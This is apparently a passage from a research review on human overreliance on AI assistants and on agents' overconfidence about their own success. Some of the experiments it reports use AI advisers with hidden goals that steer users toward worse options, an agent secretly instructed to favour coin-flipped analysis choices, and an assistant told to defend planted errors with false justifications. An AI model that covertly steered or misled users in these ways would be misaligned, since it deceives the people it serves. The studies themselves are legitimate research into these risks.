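Experiments 2, 3 and 4 (812, 843 and 853 people) added payment for accuracy. Some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The others' pay didn't depend on accuracy. In experiment 3, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. Experiment 4 kept the reminder but showed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now show AI summaries.

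| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 4, the AI's answers filled gaps in people's knowledge, but they must also have led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have known or guessed the right answer. Of every 100 questions, unpaid participants without AI declined 35, got 27 right and got 38 wrong. Those who saw the AI's answers declined 1, got 7 right and got 92 wrong. Of the 54 additional errors, 34 replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a right answer.

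In experiment 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among unpaid participants, average confidence without AI was 29.6, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, it was 75.9, although they got only 10% right. Among paid participants, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. Asking for a rating may have encouraged guessing, which would explain why fewer people declined to answer in this experiment.

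These ratings measured how confident people were in their answers, so someone who had copied the AI's answer could give a high rating because they trusted the AI, without feeling they knew more about films. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. Their own experiments can't separate confidence in oneself from confidence in the AI. But a person who no longer distinguishes the two has lost the information they need to decide whether to rely on the AI.

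### What payment repaired

Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining, so answering paid on average only if their chance of being right was above 50%. Those without AI came fairly close to that standard. In experiment 3, they answered 59 of every 100 questions and got 27 right, which cost them about 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI answered 92 of every 100 and got 16 right, which cost them about 36 cents over six questions.

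Payment helped people get more answers right when they had AI. It narrowed the accuracy gap between the groups with and without AI from 17 percentage points to 11 in experiment 3, and from 20 to 13 in experiment 4. The gap in declining hardly changed, going from 30 points to 33 in experiment 3 and from 34 to 32 in experiment 4. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign of this. Payment made people a little more willing to decline whether or not they had AI.

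Participants rewarded for accuracy also consulted the AI less, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions in experiment 3, compared with 5.3 for those without the reward. If people had consulted the AI only because they thought it knew better, the reward should have made them use it more, so some had probably used it to save effort. The most anyone could win was 60 cents, and a larger reward might help more.

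### What wrong advice can show

In most experiments the AI is often right, so it is hard to say whether following it is a fault. Marcoccia and colleagues made it almost always wrong so that a drop in "I don't know" answers could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Relying on it did lead to wrong answers, but participants had little reason to suspect that the tool was so bad at these questions. Someone who thinks an assistant is right three quarters of the time, and whose own guess is right a quarter of the time, should follow it and never answer "I don't know". By Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, the participants' error was overestimating the tool's accuracy, and the researchers had chosen the questions to make that estimate wrong.

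We can therefore infer little about ordinary use from the drop in accuracy. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three got the hardest one wrong but were frequently right on the others. If people adopt a right AI answer 90% of the time, and do as badly as the unpaid participants in experiment 2 when the AI is wrong, access to AI would increase the number of right answers as long as the AI was right on more than about 23% of the questions.

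The drop in "I don't know" answers may carry over better, but nobody has tested whether it is as large when the AI is usually right. If it is, people will give more right answers overall but be worse at noticing when neither their own answer nor the AI's should be believed.

Other research on advice finds the opposite bias. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers and used the advice less than they could have. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, too, people switched to the AI's answer only about 30% of the time. Those participants had already given their own answer, whereas the film participants could see the AI's answer before they had one. The order may explain part of the difference, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

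### An agent that takes sides

Unlike film questions, which have right answers, much expert work consists of choosing between several reasonable options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial of that assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical estimation of what caused an outcome.

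The participants spent about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized an advisory service for farms, and the analysts had to estimate its effect and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out, they had four analytical decisions to make on the way, each with two defensible options:

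- They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost.
- They could compare farms by adjusting for differences in level, or use difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time.
- They could assess all member farms or only the enrolled ones.
- They could count every farm equally or weight farms by production.

For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent which side to take, and also told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data and to switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants weren't told about the coin flips, and none guessed.

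On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of that agreement was coincidence, since chance alone would give 50%. If 14% of choices went against the agent, about another 14% probably matched it by chance. That leaves 72% determined by the coin flip, which matches the trial's own estimate that the agent's lean raised the chance of choosing an option by 72 percentage points.

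KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, explains how this came about. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

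Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly reveals its influence. Participants may have left the agent out honestly, since a person can find an argument convincing, adopt it and forget where it came from.

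The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's lean on whether to extend or end the service shifted recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But its leans on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This was an exploratory analysis of 50 people, so the exact figure means little. It makes sense, though, that a recommendation would depend on how the analyst measured the effect.

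The trial is an imperfect model of ordinary use because the agent was instructed to favour one side. The participants also knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of analytics experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Yet agents also favour some options without being told to. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

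A user can also bias an agent's analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned a belief tended to choose final analyses that fitted it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to pick whichever defensible analysis best matched a hypothesis. One agent's estimates stayed much the same, but it changed its conclusion to say that they supported the hypothesis. An analyst who mentions a hunch in a prompt could therefore get a conclusion that favours it.

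### Is deferring a mistake when no answer is correct?

Neither option in the farming trial was wrong, so reviewers looking for mistakes would find none, and nobody can count cases of overreliance or compute the usual measures of appropriate reliance.

There is a good case that the analysts did nothing wrong. If two options are equally defensible, accepting the agent's choice makes the analysis no worse on average and saves time. Working with the agent also seems to have improved the analyses. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who refused the agent's help to protect their independence would probably have produced worse work.

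However, two options that are both defensible in general may not be equally good for a particular client. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Whether a programme meets that threshold can depend on whether productivity means yield per hectare or yield for the money spent, and a board whose members are short of cash would want the second. An analyst who never considers the choice can't ask the board about it. Deferring to the agent is then a mistake, whichever option it chose, because the analyst ignores something they knew or could have found out.

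Deferring can also mislead the people who read the analysis. They may take the expert's signature as evidence of independent judgement, and agreement between experts as stronger evidence still. Suppose ten analysts, working alone, would each be equally likely to choose either of two options. At least nine would then agree only 2% of the time. If they all used agents that preferred the same option, and each analyst followed that preference 86% of the time, at least nine would agree 58% of the time, and readers would see a near-consensus that came from one model's default.

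Choosing the option the agent favoured is therefore evidence of influence, but not enough to show overreliance. A fairer test would check whether analysts make the same choice after hearing the best case for both options. The trial did not test that, so it can't show how many analysts had a real preference that the agent overrode. The 60% who switched sides may have changed their minds for good reasons, but they usually heard the reasons for only one side.

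In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, summarized in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants rated four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. One option was the best by design, so the researchers could measure mistaken deference. Advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option multiplied the odds that people preferred that option by five to eight. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser, so feeling helped was almost no guide to whether the advice was good.

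Expertise seems to protect people better when work can be clearly invalid. In the farming trial, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring assessment. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so that they could break the task down and scrutinize the agent's work. With 20 participants this is only suggestive, but an expert can recognize a broken analysis, while there is no error to recognize when an agent presents a one-sided choice between two sound methods.

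### Signs of overreliance in interaction logs

If people can't report how much an AI influenced them, their behaviour might reveal it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people, mostly students. The participants used an assistant based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarize a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the assistant's answers, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and told the assistant to defend them. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors left in the participant's final work. For the ranking, they compared scores with and without the assistant.

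They cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group windows with similar activity. Five patterns were linked to overreliance:

- **Copying.** In trip planning, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and often revised the text.
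- **Reading first.** In the summary and the trip, people with low overreliance scrolled carefully through the task soon after starting.
- **Going back.** In the ranking, people with high overreliance returned to the assistant's answer for each item. Those with low overreliance read it and then did the ranking themselves.
- **Editing.** In the summary, people with high overreliance scrolled roughly through the page and pasted long passages at the end. Those with low overreliance changed specific places.
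- **Hesitating.** In the ranking, some people with high overreliance paused for a long time, wrote and rewrote a question to the assistant, and then accepted its answer.

The last pattern was seen in only nine people, but it shows how doubt can fail to protect a user. These people suspected something was wrong and asked the assistant about it, and it gave them a convincing but false justification. Asking the same system again doesn't verify its answer, because the reply isn't independent evidence.

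Some of these signs appear early enough for a warning. Careful reading appeared about 16 seconds into the trip task, and software could count unedited pastes as they happen. Liu and colleagues present the patterns as a first step towards detecting overreliance in real time, but much more evidence is needed to build a working alarm. Of the 54 groups of activity that passed the study's reliability checks, 36 had no clear link to high or low overreliance. The signs also differed between tasks, so a detector that worked for travel planning might not work for summaries.

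A more basic problem is that each window was given the participant's overreliance score for the whole task. The patterns therefore help to identify people who tend to accept errors, but not the moment when someone accepts one. Every participant also used an assistant full of planted errors, under a time limit that made its help necessary. With a better assistant, the same copying would usually be efficient. If 95 of 100 passages pasted unedited were right, a warning at every paste would interrupt the user needlessly 95 times. A warning would be more useful if it appeared only when the user pasted a passage in which the model has low confidence.

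Logs may be more useful for decisions that have no correct answer to score them against. In the farming trial, the conversation log showed whether the agent had argued for an option before the analyst took a position, and whether the analyst had asked about the alternative. Software could detect both early enough for the analyst to reconsider, without any information about which option was better.

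## Which aids and training improve reliance?

If experience teaches people too slowly where a model fails, someone could work it out from data and tell them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a largely automatic method for this. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide it into four stages:

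1. Sort a set of test cases by whether the model gets them right or wrong.
2. Use software to find groups of cases in which the model often fails, and describe each group in words.
3. Turn each description into a guideline, such as not using the model for linear equations, and teach it to users.
4. Test whether the teaching helped.

Mozannar and colleagues also accounted for how people behaved before any teaching, so they could teach people to use the AI more as well as less. In each lesson, participants tried an example and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a description of the group the example belonged to, with accuracy figures for people and for the AI, and could look through more examples.

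The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
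| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on the photographs and made people faster, but did not help on the multiple-choice questions. Instead of lessons, some participants saw a recommendation beside each case to use or ignore the AI. They scored 69.8% on the multiple-choice questions, a drop that could be due to chance.

The results may differ between the tasks partly because knowing when to trust the model was more useful in the image task, where people and the model were about equally accurate. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than the participants, so someone who learns that it is weak in a subject may still do better to accept its answer than to guess.

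### What is worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues examined the method stage by stage to find out why it had failed with a language model. They first asked whether the model's errors formed patterns worth teaching, and defined two measures for this:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

The accounts clerk's assistant made 21 errors on 200 invoices, 20 of them on foreign invoices. Suppose ten of the foreign invoices include a discount, and the assistant gets eight of those wrong.

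| Possible lesson | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful with all invoices | 21/21 = 100% | 21/179 = 0.12 |
| Be careful with foreign invoices | 20/21 = 95% | 20/80 = 0.25 |
| Be careful with foreign invoices that include a discount | 8/21 = 38% | 8/2 = 4 |

The broadest lesson covers every error but doesn't help the clerk choose what to check, while the narrowest is usually right but misses 13 errors. Stringham and colleagues looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three, though they acknowledge that the threshold should depend on the stakes. The lesson about foreign invoices would not meet that threshold, even though it saves the clerk the most time. For the clerk, checking saves time whenever accuracy is below 95%, which corresponds to a threshold of only about 0.05.

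Teachable patterns did exist in a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one required. GPT-3.5 had five skills above the threshold, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who learned that pattern would have had no warning of most of the model's errors. A user who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o would also have had to drop at least four of the five lessons or risk relying on the new model too little. As models improve, teachers may have to update their lessons more often for a smaller benefit.

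Finding the patterns automatically was less reliable. Stringham and colleagues scored how well the software's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Mozannar's method scored between 2.4 and 3.3, depending on the model and the questions. A simpler method, giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored between 2.2 and 4.5.

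Stringham and colleagues also objected to the final test, which measured how often the person and the AI together reached the right answer, because a person can correctly foresee that the model will fail and still not know the answer. They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, gave them Mozannar's original lessons and asked again. Eighteen of the people got better at anticipating the model's errors, and the average improvement was large.

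This evidence is promising but weak. The study had no comparison group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so some might have improved without the lessons. The researchers recruited doctoral students and their friends, because online workers in a pilot had often given nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. Some participants also applied lessons where they didn't fit. Their ability to anticipate errors rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios.

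### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Other aids come with the answer, so users don't have to remember a lesson. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links to sources. They gave 308 people eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta got half of them wrong.

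| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.

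Most participants benefited little from the sources directly, since 189 of the 308 never opened one. People rejected 37% of Theta's wrong answers when they opened a source, 24% when they left the links unopened, and 20% when there were no links. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate. A link that is broken or doesn't support the claim could make an answer look trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

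Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the difference.

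Explanations don't always increase overreliance. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations didn't make people rely more on wrong verdicts. Participants could also consult evidence, and often used it to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared explanations with passages retrieved from the source document. Both helped people check answers faster than the document alone, with no loss of accuracy. But explanations increased reliance on the AI, while passages reduced it.

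A likely reason is that a passage is evidence from outside the model, whereas an explanation comes from the same system as the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well a model's justifications help people judge whether its answers are right, and found that improving the justifications required outside information suited to the subject.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested it with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

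When the AI's advice was wrong, forcing reduced how often people followed it from 64% to 48% and raised how often they chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI got 49% right on the same meals, so forcing undid only part of the harm. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. These figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the advice was right, which nearly offset the gain when it was wrong.

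Participants also found the system more complex with forcing. The more people trusted a design or wanted to use it, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. A company that chose the design its users liked best could therefore let more errors through. Forcing helped most among people who enjoy mentally demanding activities, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in that trait.

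*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared a stronger form of forcing with the highlighting and the reminder to verify. The AI gave arguments for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out which answer the arguments supported. On the law-school questions, this reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 37%, and of right advice from 66% to 58%.

In the experiment's other task, people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. With plain advice, they moved more than halfway towards the AI's estimate 80% of the time when it was better than their own and 61% of the time when it wasn't. When the AI left out the last step of its calculation, both figures were 45%, so people no longer distinguished good estimates from bad ones, perhaps because many didn't think the calculation was worth the effort. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the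 time they had spent on their own estimate.

Like highlighting, leaving the answer unstated reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve appropriate reliance. All three interventions made people rate the advice as less helpful. Every participant answered alone before seeing the advice, which is itself a kind of forcing, so the experiment measured only what the interventions added to that step.

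Answering first also removes much of the reason for having an assistant. A clerk who works out every invoice before looking at the assistant's figure saves no time. A less demanding approach is to ask people questions about the AI's plan instead of having them do the task. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether its draft was ready. Asking about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort, but participants found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed. Combining the two kinds of question may have been worse than asking only about assumptions.

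### When the assistant asks the questions

Many assistants now ask clarifying questions before they answer, which can improve the answer but also changes how people treat it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Each decision came with strict requirements, and two of the assistant's three recommendations broke one requirement each. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed the answers in its recommendation.

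The questions led people to accept more recommendations without changes, both correct ones (76%, up from 61%) and faulty ones (52%, up from 39%). People were more satisfied, felt less need to double-check, and spent 55 seconds reading a recommendation instead of 81. Their ratings of trust in the assistant did not change significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

People were most likely to overlook errors closely related to something the assistant had asked about. For example, it might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a suitable lock that would arrive a week after the deadline. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error concerned something the assistant had not asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel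 settled. Alternatively, people may look less closely at a paragraph that reflects their own choice, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The questions did reduce requests for changes based on personal preference, from 19% of recommendations to 11%, presumably because the assistant had already taken those preferences into account. An assistant could keep this benefit and reduce the risk by running extra checks on the parts it has asked about, or by showing which requirements it has checked.

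### Warnings from organizations

Companies, hospitals and public bodies increasingly offer assistants under their own name, usually with a notice that the AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* finds weak and mixed evidence that such notices work. In one trial, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but no less influenced by particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. They improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task.

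An organization's marketing can also undo its own warning, because people may assume that someone has already checked the answers of an assistant promoted as reliable. Publishing the correct information elsewhere does not necessarily protect the organization from liability. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the right information was on its website.

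The review found few studies of such assistants in real use. Most related experiments measure whether people relied on an answer, but not whether they doubted or tried to check it. An organization that knows only that customers accepted a wrong answer can't tell whether they needed a better warning or an easier way to check.

### Choosing better or just accepting more

As with expressed uncertainty, a good aid widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The table shows how each aid changed acceptance rates, in percentage points, compared with the same advice without the aid.

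| Aid | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | +6 | −10 | +16 |
| Explanations | +11 | +5 | +6 |
| Reminder to verify (law-school questions) | +5 | −12 | +17 |
| Unstated answer (law-school questions) | −8 | −19 | +11 |
| Forcing (meals, estimated) | −5 | −16 | +11 |
| Clarifying questions | +15 | +13 | +2 |

The experiments used different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. Only sources and the reminder improved both figures. The evidence for sources is stronger, because the reminder's success may have been due to chance and similar warnings failed elsewhere. Clarifying questions mostly made people accept more advice, while forcing mostly made them accept less, although it reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than of right advice.

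A wider gap doesn't always mean more right answers, because that also depends on how often the assistant is right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources alone gave the widest gap. But if people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, they would get more answers right with sources and an explanation than with sources alone once the assistant was right more than 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% right with both and 69% with sources alone.

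### Why cheap checks matter

If checking is quick enough, people don't need to know where the model is weak. A warning to be careful makes people doubt everything a little more, but it doesn't make errors easier to find. The clerk who takes such a warning seriously will check every invoice, at 5 minutes each. Suppose instead that the assistant displayed the relevant line of the tax table beside each figure, and that this cut a check to 30 seconds. Checking every invoice would then be faster than the clerk's best policy with five-minute checks, which averaged 3 minutes per invoice and required knowing that foreign invoices were riskier.

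The benefit depends on how many errors the quick check catches. If it caught 80% of them, the average time lost would be 2.6 minutes, still less than under the best policy with slow checks. If it caught only 37%, the share of wrong answers that people rejected after opening Theta's sources, the average would rise to 7.1 minutes, and the clerk would do better to use the slow check on every invoice.

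Experiments suggest that people catch more AI errors when checking takes less effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. In a small pilot by Zheng and colleagues, six of 21 people noticed when a recommendation broke a requirement listed on the same screen, but only one noticed when it contradicted a source they would have had to open.

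Making checking easier may not be enough if people have no habit of checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated users who influence one another. Easier checking alone did not reduce the harm, because the simulated users still copied others who accepted AI outputs unchecked. When they could see others checking, nearly all of them began to check. Although these users were simulated, the result suggests that a team might gain more from recording who checked each output than from adding another warning.

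## Can an agent tell that it is going to fail?

A person can usually judge an assistant's answer soon after reading it. An agent may work for hours and change dozens of files, so its supervisor would like to know how likely the whole task is to succeed. An estimate would help the supervisor decide whether to hand over the task, when to step in during the work, and which results to check afterwards.

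An agent's confidence in each step does not give the probability that it will complete the task. If an agent is 99% sure of each of 50 steps, multiplying the figures gives a 61% chance that every step is right. This estimate of success may be too low, because agents can repair their own mistakes. It may also be far too high, because an agent that misreads the request at the start can carry out every later step correctly, and be rightly sure of each, while solving the wrong problem.

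Other ways of combining the steps' scores do no better. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, scored each action by the probability the model gave its words, then used the average, lowest, first or last of these scores for the whole task. With one model on telecom support tasks, the average gave an AUROC of 0.73, but the first step's score gave 0.23 because it was usually higher in failed runs than in successful ones. No rule worked everywhere, and 91 of the 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set had an AUROC below 0.5, the level of chance.

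### Forecasts of software work

The alternative is to ask for the overall probability directly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software. The changes averaged 107 lines across four files, and hidden tests checked whether each one worked. For each task, a second copy of the same model, which could read files but not run code, estimated the chance of success.

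The researchers asked the second copy for this estimate before the work, when it saw only the task and the existing code, and again afterward, when it also saw the finished patch (the set of changes). In a variant of the later review, they told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
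| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All the average forecasts in the table are much too high. Forecasts made before the agent started work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, although they used less information. With 100 tasks the differences could be chance, but they went the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch raises the model's confidence. In one task, the forecast before the work was 45%, because the agent might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing copy forecast an 82%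 chance of success, but the patch failed.

The researchers also asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, which is below its actual success rate. They call this drop "cold feet". Claude's forecast fell by 46 percentage points on tasks that succeeded and by 38 on tasks that failed, so the drop was not a useful sign of failure. For GPT and Gemini, the size of the change was not significantly related to the outcome.

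Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts by 12 to 15 points and roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, an ordinary review put a one-line patch's chance of success at 85%. The bug-hunting review put it at 25% because another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and the patch did fail. But GPT's forecasts fell by about as much on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), so its reviews became more pessimistic without getting better at separating the two. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell further on bad patches than on good ones, but the difference was not significant.

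A more structured review may do better. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) scored patches against written criteria based on the software project, without running the code. The scores separated good patches from bad ones for the same task with an average AUROC of 0.83. However, the tasks came from an easier benchmark. The AUROC was also lower (0.76) for good patches written differently from the reference solution, so the criteria may partly reward resemblance to that solution.

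### What rescaling can and cannot fix

If a model is always too optimistic, the obvious remedy is to lower its forecasts. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve to past results and using it to convert each stated probability into a more realistic one. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's forecasts of finished patches, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. (Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically score about 0.04 or worse on 100 new tasks, so they probably fitted and tested the curve on the same ones.)

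The AUROC stayed at 0.58, because the curve never changes the order of the forecasts. A simplified example with similar figures shows what this means for a supervisor. Suppose an agent produces 100 patches, 35 of them right, and gives only two different forecasts:

| Agent's forecast | Patches | Right | Rescaled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 21 | 42% |
| 66% | 50 | 14 | 28% |

Rescaling lowers the average forecast from 73% to 35%, which matches the actual success rate, and reduces the calibration error from 0.38 to zero. But a supervisor who checks only the 50 patches with the lower forecast will find 36 of the 65 bad ones, compared with 32 or 33 if the 50 were picked at random. Rescaling is useful for showing that neither group is safe to accept unchecked, but it barely helps the supervisor choose which patches to check.

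Average overconfidence can also disappear simply because a model gets better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that gave every task a 77% chance of success would have been badly overconfident at the start and nearly calibrated at the end, even though its estimates never distinguished the tasks it would pass from those it would fail.

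OpenAI also found that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, often because the tests reject correct patches or accept incomplete ones. Some of the failures in Kaddour and colleagues' study may therefore have been successes. Even if the tests for every broken task had rejected a correct patch, the true success rates would be about 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the forecasts made before the work and in ordinary reviews afterwards. Those forecasts were therefore still overconfident, but GPT and Claude might not have been overconfident after looking for bugs. The AUROC figures are less reliable, because random grading errors pull them towards 0.5.

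### Learning from failure

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same combination of overconfidence and weak discrimination in a wider range of models. They first asked the models to forecast their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at separating the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although successive Claude models improved.

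They then tested whether models learn from their failures. Each model received nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do, so accepting every contract, or accepting at random, would earn nothing on average. The model could still see earlier contracts and their results.

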